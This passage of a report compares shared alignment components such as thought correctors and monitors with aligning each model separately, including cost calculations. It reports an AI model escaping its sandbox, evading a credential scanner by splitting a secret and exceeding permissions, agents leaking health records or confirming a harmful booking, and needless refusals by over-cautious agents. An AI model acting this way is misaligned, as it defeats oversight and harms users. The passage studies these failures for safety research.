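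Results on factual questions are less predictable. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models check facts better than they recall them only at certain levels of exposure to those facts in training. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares checkers of different strengths. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, a checker the same size as the model it checked, but from another family, did as well as a much stronger one. Stronger checkers did better on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer rather than choose it.

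For the schools policy, a small model can probably detect whether an answer tells a pupil how many tablets are dangerous, even if a much more capable model wrote it, but it probably can't detect a hidden flaw in a large program written by that model. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones in four games, including one that involved finding backdoors in code. Success fell below 52% when the stronger model was 400 Elo points ahead, a gap at which the stronger player in a chess match would be expected to score about 91% of the points. The results differed a lot between games.

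A corrector also has to write the replacement. If it finds a flaw in a proof it couldn't have written, it may only be able to delete the proof.

### An agent's harm can come before its answer

An agent works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Suppose a school uses Rented as an agent, and a teacher asks it to send parents the details of a class trip.

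| Step | The agent's thought | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to know who is going | Open the class register |
| 2 | The lunches depend on allergies | Open the health records |
| 3 | One file will be easier to read | Put names, allergies and times in a spreadsheet |
| 4 | The file is too big to attach | Create a link that anyone can open |
| 5 | The parents need the link | Email the link to the parents |

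The agent then tells the teacher that it has sent the details. By then the children's health records would be open to anyone with the link, but Aligner would return the agent's sentence unchanged because nothing is wrong with the sentence itself.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) gives three conditions for an acceptable action. It has to serve the user's instruction rather than someone else's, avoid unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and contribute to the task. Step 4 meets the first and third conditions but fails the second. Schools share many files by open link, so the checker can't detect the failure from the tool call alone and has to know what went into the spreadsheet. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore separates judging each action from judging the whole sequence, and both judgements use the history.

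A text editor can step in earlier by editing the agent's thoughts. Before step 4 runs, it could replace the thought with "This file contains health records, so I should take out the allergies or use the parents' private folder." The agent would then choose a new tool call. The editor doesn't change the agent or its tools, so one editor could in principle serve many agents.

### One thought corrector on ten agents

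*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to correct an agent's thoughts. The model receives the instruction, the tool names, the earlier thoughts and results, and the agent's current thought. It copies a good thought and rewrites a bad one with as small a change as possible. Bad thoughts include unsafe plans and needless refusals.

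The corrector was used unchanged with ten agents. The benchmark has 1,000 groups of four related tasks. Two tasks in each group are especially informative: one looks risky but is authorised, and the other looks routine but requires a forbidden action. The table gives six agents' scores before and after adding the corrector. Overall safety covers all four kinds of task.

| Agent | Authorised tasks completed | Forbidden actions blocked | Overall safety |
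|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% → 57.8% | 99.5% → 99.5% | 99.4% → 95.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% → 68.4% | 99.5% → 99.3% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% → 58.9% | 91.2% → 95.9% | 93.1% → 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0% → 63.0% | 82.2% → 97.0% | 93.2% → 97.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% → 55.6% | 87.2% → 97.0% | 95.3% → 97.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% → 10.6% | 78.7% → 87.1% | 73.4% → 80.4% |

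Across all ten agents, the shared component raised completion of authorised tasks by 18.2 points on average and blocking of forbidden actions by 5.4 points. This is the best evidence so far that a small shared component can improve much stronger models from several developers. For the most cautious agents, the benefit came almost entirely from fewer needless refusals. GuardAgent, a rival method that writes code to block tool calls, could not reduce these refusals. With it, GPT-5.5 blocked 99.9% of forbidden actions but completed only 18.2% of the authorised tasks.

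GPT-5.5's overall safety fell by 3.9 points, but its blocking of disguised forbidden actions didn't change, so the fall must have come from the other three kinds of task. If it came from only one of them, safety on that kind of task fell by about 16 points. Perhaps the agent took more risks once it stopped refusing authorised work.

The team built both the corrector and the benchmark, and trained the corrector on separate tasks made on the same principle, so a test on another team's benchmark would be valuable. Language models simulated the tools and judged the results. To check the scoring, people rated the same runs. They agreed on the risk of the tool calls 91.5% of the time, but gave identical helpfulness scores on a four-point scale only 49.6% of the time. The completion figures are therefore less certain than the safety figures.

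### Correcting the reasoning may not correct the action

A thought corrector relies on the agent acting on what it has written. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where one screen shows a fact that makes a later action harmful. In one case, an agent wrote that the MRI scan it was booking was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking. At its default setting, one DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, and Qwen3.8-Max did so in 62%. When models ran without written reasoning, they never mentioned the crucial fact in 98.8% of the harmful runs, so a corrector would have had little relevant text to work from.

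The two results can both be right, because a thought corrector writes a decision, which may be easier to act on than the concerns the agents in SEAM wrote down. Developers should still measure what the agent does, not only whether its thoughts improve.

Developers can also transfer reasoning between models as text. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix programs with small edits, then inserted its written reasoning into other models, which wrote the repairs. With this reasoning, the untrained base model gained 73% of the improvement in passing tests that training had produced, and its average edit fell from 13.7 lines to 6.5. Larger and stronger models also made more precise edits when given the reasoning. The models don't need to share weights or a tokenizer, but the developer must be able to insert text into the target model's reasoning. The company can do this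 with Rented only if its API allows it.

The evidence on safety is harder to interpret. *Thought Manipulation* (2025) gave reasoning models thoughts written by well-aligned ordinary chat models, and safety against jailbreaks improved by 10% on average. But inserting an empty thought, or cutting the borrowed one in half, also helped, so some of the improvement may have come from less reasoning. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) similarly finds that alignment weakens during long reasoning, and that repeating the user's prompt after the reasoning helps restore it. This method operates on text and needs no trained component.

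### What OpenAI added for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, following the benchmark's own instructions. In another, a scanner blocked it from using a credential, so it split the credential into pieces that the scanner didn't recognise. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

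Before restoring limited access, OpenAI made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model further, partly to help it remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing. The monitor is the easiest of these to share between models. The tests can be shared too, but they cover one model's failures, and the training has to be repeated for each model.

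OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved and says that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but it gives no figures. It rated everything they missed as low in severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop and that failed only because it timed out. The comparison is rough because the model didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour in the replay.

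### Outputs and dispositions

An external component changes a system's output but not the target model's dispositions, which are its tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations. If Rented tends to take the easiest route whatever the permissions, a corrector may stop it from creating an open link today, but tomorrow the easiest route may be one the corrector doesn't recognise. OpenAI's model behaved like this when it treated the scanner as an obstacle to get round.

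A component is also more likely to fail at least once when an agent makes repeated attempts. Suppose it stops 99% of harmful actions. A single attempt by a chatbot has a 1% chance of getting through, but if an agent makes 50 attempts during a long job, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This assumes each attempt has the same chance, and an agent that learns from being blocked would succeed more often.

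Many uses need only reliable outputs. A parent who asks a school chatbot about term dates is affected only by the combined behaviour of the model and its corrector, and has no reason to care what the model would have written alone. Correcting outputs is enough when every output passes through the component, the harm is visible in the text, and an occasional miss does limited damage. A chatbot that only answers pupils' questions could meet all three conditions.

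The reply fails when the model can act through routes the component doesn't cover, when the harm is spread over many steps, or when the model is too strong for the component to judge its work. It also fails if the model leaves the system. If the company published Large's weights, other people could run Large without the corrector. If Large wrote training data for its successor, it might pass on traits the corrector had hidden from users.

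Changing the weights doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, discusses research on "shallow" safety alignment, and earlier results on fine-tuning show that safety training wears off easily. OpenAI changed both the model and its surroundings, and still shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months later because the model exceeded its permissions. For agents with broad access, a shared component makes more sense as an addition to training than as a replacement.

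### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the company puts two correctors on its chatbot for schools. One removes dangerous doses from answers, and the other fills in missing facts. Each passes its own tests. But if the second runs after the first, it may put the dose back into an answer about overdoses because the answer is vague without it.

A model with k optional components has 2ᵏ possible configurations, before counting the order in which the components run. Five models with three optional components each have 40 in total. The software that runs an agent, such as Codex or OpenClaw, adds more configurations. In AgentBoundary, GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks in Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw. The corrector then added 13.7 points in OpenClaw, less than half of what it added to GPT-5.5 alone.

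The same experiments include a clearer failure. When Yang, Mi and colleagues connected the untrained corrector to GPT-5.5, the share of forbidden actions that GPT-5.5 blocked fell from 99.5% to 87.6%. With Qwen3.5-397B, the untrained corrector slightly improved blocking. An earlier thought corrector with 7 billion parameters raised completion of authorised tasks by 15 points for Gemini and 4 points for GPT-5.5, but lowered it by 1 point for a small Nemotron model. Testing the correctors alone could not have revealed these differences.

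Some mismatches between a shared component and a new model are simple but easy to miss. *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (2025) moved an interface made for Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Qwen2.5 wrote "use desklamp 1", which the interface accepted. Qwen3 added a few words to the command, and the interface no longer recognised it. A safety check that looks for particular commands could fail in the same way, without an error message.

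Teams of agents raise the same problem. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* that these teams fail even when each agent does well by itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a team's record and tell each agent which of its actions had helped or harmed the task. With agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this raised the score on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 46.6%, about six more problems out of 30. With Claude 3 Haiku, coding scores fell slightly. The tests measured ability rather than safety, but they suggest that a shared component can work on the whole team's record rather than on each agent separately.

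### One flaw in every model

Suppose each of the company's five models has a 2% chance of failing against a new attack. With five independent safeguards, the chance that all five models fail is about three in a billion. If all five rely on one shared safeguard and it decides the outcome, the chance is 2%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, 0.1 models per attack. Sharing concentrates the failures, so the company can't switch to another model when one fails. (Sharing also means that one repair fixes all five.)

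Nobody seems to have measured a flaw spreading through a shared alignment component. The nearest evidence is about models that make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that employers using the same scoring rule can all be worse off, and to Bommasani and colleagues (2022), who studied how systems built on shared pretrained parts reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work suggesting that language models with common components tend to give correlated outputs.

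Models from different developers don't fail independently either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some answers may have been in the models' training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Buying five safeguards from five companies would therefore give less protection than the three-in-a-billion figure suggests.

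The size of the excess agreement between models is disputed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the measured excess can almost vanish, depending on what the analyst counts as independence. Suppose two models each miss 5% of 80 easy questions and 80% of 20 hard ones, so that each misses 20% overall. An analyst using only the overall rate would expect both models to miss about 4 of the same questions. They will share about 13, even if their errors are independent once difficulty is taken into account. The excess would then not be evidence that the models share components. But a company that keeps one model as a backup for the other would still have about 13 questions that both get wrong, whatever the cause.

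*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when a checker fails on the same cases as the model it checks, measured oversight can look stable while the true error rate rises. The company would have this problem if it built its corrector on Small and then used another version of Small to judge the corrected answers. A judge from a different model family, with people checking a sample of its verdicts, would be more likely to find errors the corrector missed.

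## When is sharing cheaper than aligning each model?

If sharing a component saved enough money, the company might accept the risk that one flaw would affect every model. The savings depend largely on how many models the component serves and how many answers they give.

### The break-even rule

Say that aligning one model by itself costs A, so that aligning N models separately costs N × A. A shared component costs S to make, c to fit and test on each model, and e in extra computing for each of Q answers. Sharing is cheaper when

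S + N × c + Q × e < N × A.

Solving for Q gives the number of answers at which the saving runs out:

Q = (N × (A − c) − S) / e.

*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses a formula of the same form to work out when a set of examples from an expensive model pays for itself. The formula divides the one-time cost of the examples by the saving on each task. A corrector does the reverse, saving money at the start and then costing money on every answer.

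N includes any successor models the component serves before it needs replacing, and Q covers the answers from all of these models. If c is as large as A, sharing is not cheaper for any number of models. A has to include testing, because separately aligned models need it too. The rule compares only costs, so it assumes that both approaches produce acceptable models.

### MetaAligner's GPU hours

Yang and colleagues report how long it took to train each MetaAligner corrector and to align Llama2-Chat-7B directly by three other methods. The hours cover training for both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and the win rates are averages over each dataset's criteria. MODPO is a version of DPO for several criteria, and MORLHF is RLHF with a weighted sum of rewards.

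| Method | GPU-hours | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 247.34 | 72.67% | 31.5% |
| MODPO | 405.9 | 69.0% | 34.1% |
| MORLHF | 1,892.3 | 63.84% | 31.42% |
| MetaAligner-1.1B | 120.48 | 71.5% | 28.25% |
| MetaAligner-7B | 242.68 | 80.83% | 49.83% |
| MetaAligner-13B | 403.44 | 82.67% | 61.75% |

For one model, the 7B corrector saves less than five GPU-hours of training over supervised fine-tuning, so the reason to choose it would be its higher win rates.

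For ten models of this size, fine-tuning takes 2,473 hours and the corrector still takes 243, a saving of about 2,231 hours. If each correction takes one extra GPU-second and c is zero, the corrections use up that saving after about 8 million answers. A service that answers a million questions a day would reach that number in eight days.

The same calculation against MORLHF gives 67 million answers, but this overstates the benefit of sharing. MORLHF's hours include training seven reward models, which a developer could reuse for the next target, so aligning a second model would take fewer hours.

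The corrector has a greater advantage with larger targets because A grows with the target's size and S doesn't. If fine-tuning time is proportional to the number of parameters, one 70-billion-parameter model takes as long to fine-tune as ten 7-billion-parameter models. In that case, the company could save about 2,231 hours on Large alone.

One GPU-second per correction is only an assumption, and the true figure depends heavily on how busy the GPU is. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, compressed to 4-bit numbers, with three adapters on a single RTX 5090. It produced 889 tokens per second with 16 simultaneous requests and 1,683 with 64. At those speeds, a 300-token correction takes 0.2 to 0.3 GPU-seconds, and the ten-model saving lasts for 24 to 45 million answers. But in the AlignBeam tests by Chawla and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model took 3.3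 seconds to write an answer of at most 150 tokens. At that speed, the saving would last for only 2.4 million answers. (The tests used different GPUs, so these are rough comparisons.)

These figures also assume that the GPU has other work to do between corrections. If the company rents a GPU just for the corrector and leaves it running, it pays for 24 GPU-hours a day and uses up the 2,231 hours in 93 days, even if nobody asks a question. A company with little traffic would do better to run the corrector on a GPU it already uses, or to pay a provider per request.

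### What fitting and testing add

Chawla and colleagues used eight main sets of safety prompts, about 3,900 prompts in total. At the 16.9 seconds per answer they measured for AlignBeam on Llama-3.1-8B, running all eight sets once takes about 18 GPU-hours, before any judge scores the answers. If c is one such pass for each of ten models, it takes 180 of the 2,231 hours. Running five passes per model to try different settings would take 900 hours and leave enough for about 4.8 million corrections instead of 8 million.

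Staff time could matter much more than GPU time. *AlienLM* (2026) gives a cloud price of $2 to $4 per hour for an A100, the type of GPU that Yang and colleagues used. Assuming $3 an hour for the GPU and $100 an hour for an engineer, the 247 hours of supervised fine-tuning cost about $740, which is less than one day of the engineer's work. So if fitting and testing the corrector takes a day longer per model than fine-tuning and testing the model itself, sharing loses money however many models there are. If it takes a day less, the saving per model roughly doubles.

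A difference of one working day in staff time can therefore outweigh everything in the table of GPU hours, and developers rarely publish their staff time. Correctors may have a low c, since Ji and colleagues used the same Aligner on eleven models without adjusting it. Methods that act inside the target or on its token probabilities probably need more fitting. For example, AlignBeam needed its own setting for the mathematics model, and steering vectors need a new strength for each target. But fine-tuning also requires a search for settings, so c could still be well below A.

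### The advertised savings

Yang and colleagues advertise a saving of up to 93.63% of GPU hours, which compares the smallest corrector, at 120.48 hours, with MORLHF, the slowest method in the table. The small corrector did better than MORLHF on HH-RLHF but worse on UltraFeedback, with 28.25% against 31.42%. The 7B corrector beat MORLHF on both datasets and took 87% fewer hours, so 87% is a fairer headline figure. The 7B corrector took 2% fewer hours than supervised fine-tuning.

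Ji and colleagues say that aligning a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO takes 11.25 times the resources needed to train Aligner-7B, and aligning it with RLHF takes 22.5 times. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratios are 1.125 and 2.25. They assume that all the models involved in RLHF are the same size and that the developer splits the models being trained across GPUs with ZeRO-3, a standard method.

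The ratios match a count of memory. In a common training setup, each parameter being trained takes 16 bytes to store the weight, its gradient and the optimiser state, while each parameter of a frozen model takes 2 bytes.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Bytes per parameter | Ratio to Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner | Corrector | None | 16 | 1 |
| DPO | Target | Copy of the starting model | 18 | 1.125 |
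| RLHF | Target and a critic, which predicts rewards | Copy of the starting model, reward model | 36 | 2.25 |

A 70-billion-parameter target has ten times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter corrector, which multiplies both ratios by ten.

Memory determines how many GPUs a developer needs, but not how long they run. The 2.25 figure may well understate how long RLHF takes, because the target model has to generate new answers throughout training. MORLHF took more than seven times as long as supervised fine-tuning, although that total includes the time spent on the reward models.

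For DPO on a large model, the ratio of 11.25 is probably too high for many developers because it assumes that they train every weight. A developer who trains only an adapter freezes the target's weights and can switch the adapter off to recover the starting model instead of storing a copy. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter target then take about 140 GB, plus a little for the adapter, compared with 112 GB for training all of Aligner-7B. This lowers the ratio to about 1.25, although each training step still runs through the whole target model.

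### What each kind of component costs to run

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that merged weights add no overhead per query. The Q × e term therefore disappears, so heavy traffic no longer weakens the case for sharing.

A merged model, however, can follow only one policy. To serve both the public and the schools policy, the company would have to keep two copies of Small in memory, or one copy with the adapters left separate. *EpiLoRA* (2026) found that separate adapters added 0.4 to 3.0 milliseconds of GPU time per token on an H100, depending on the serving software. Even with the fastest software, running with adapters was 9% to 14% slower than running without one.

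*LoRazor* (2026) found that vLLM, a widely used serving program, handles fewer requests as the number of different adapters in use at once grows. With 128 adapters, LoRazor handled 2.55 times as many requests as vLLM on a Llama model and 3.02 times as many on a Mistral model, partly by switching adapters off for some of the work. A company that used LoRazor with a safety adapter would have to check that the model stayed safe when LoRazor switched the adapter off.

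Editing activations can slow a model down. In *DNAlign* (2026), a test at a batch size of one took 51.1 minutes with the unedited model and 71.5 minutes, 40% longer, with an editing method called RE-Control. The gap narrowed with larger batches. A fixed steering vector should add far less time, because it requires only one addition at each layer it changes.

Reading activations also takes little compute. The probe-based system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* needs 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the original system did on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the new one adds less than 1%.

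A corrector reads the first answer and writes a second one, so the relative amount of computing it adds depends on the size of the target model. According to Yang and colleagues, MetaAligner-7B needed a tenth as much computing as having Llama2-Chat-70B revise its own answers. On that basis, a 7-billion-parameter corrector would add about 10% to the computing for Large but roughly double it for Small. Users also wait longer, although *Stream Aligner* shortens the delay by correcting one sentence at a time. Batching queries reduces the relative delay from helper models in general. With *P-Aligner*, which rewrites the user's instruction, that delay was largest with few queries and shrank as their number grew.

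AlignBeam usually develops three candidates, which makes answers take 4.6 to 6.6 times as long. On Llama-3.1-8B, the time per answer rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. The extra 13.6 seconds per answer would add up to the 2,231 hours after about 590,000 answers. Developing only one candidate roughly doubles the time per answer and preserves about 80% of the safety gain.

Chawla and colleagues say that this slowdown is normal for methods that act while the model is running, since proxy-tuning took 4.9 to 5.4 times as long and Llama Guard 3.9 to 6.0 times. But they ran both methods with three candidates too, which neither needs. Even the fixed refusal opening took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as an ordinary answer, although it uses no second model. Some of the slowdown probably comes from the test software or from differences in answer length, so a well-built system might be considerably faster.

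Using a shared reward model to choose among finished answers is slow because the target has to write all the candidates first. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), writing 64 long answers took about 11 seconds on one GPU, and 8-billion-parameter reward models needed another 1.7 to 3.9 seconds to score 64 candidates. A tiny ranking model took about a tenth of a millisecond because, like a probe, it relies on the target's internals, reusing numbers already computed while the target wrote its answers.

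### Who gains most and least

Sharing a corrector saves the most compute for a developer with modest traffic and either many models or a few very large ones. If Other has 7 billion parameters and fine-tuning time rises in proportion to size, aligning the company's four open models takes about 3,200 GPU-hours per policy, compared with 243 for one corrector. Large accounts for about three-quarters of the 3,200. Rented usually can't be aligned separately, so a corrector for it only has to be worth what it costs to run.

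A developer with one small model that answers many queries gains the least from sharing. Fine-tuning that model costs about as much as training the corrector and adds nothing to the cost of each answer. The developer could still avoid the Q × e term by using a corrector only to produce training data, or by merging an old weight difference into a closely related new model.

Both A and S may be falling. Chen and colleagues ran an automated search on larger models, and the agents cost about $8,000 per model, the same as two weeks of the engineer's time at $100 an hour. If agents like these replace most of the labour in A, sharing saves less, although they could also reduce c by fitting and testing shared components. S is close to zero if an ordinary chat model can do the correcting from a prompt, as one did in tests by Azmat and colleagues. The company could then try a corrector on a single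 model without paying for any training, and stop using it if traffic grew.
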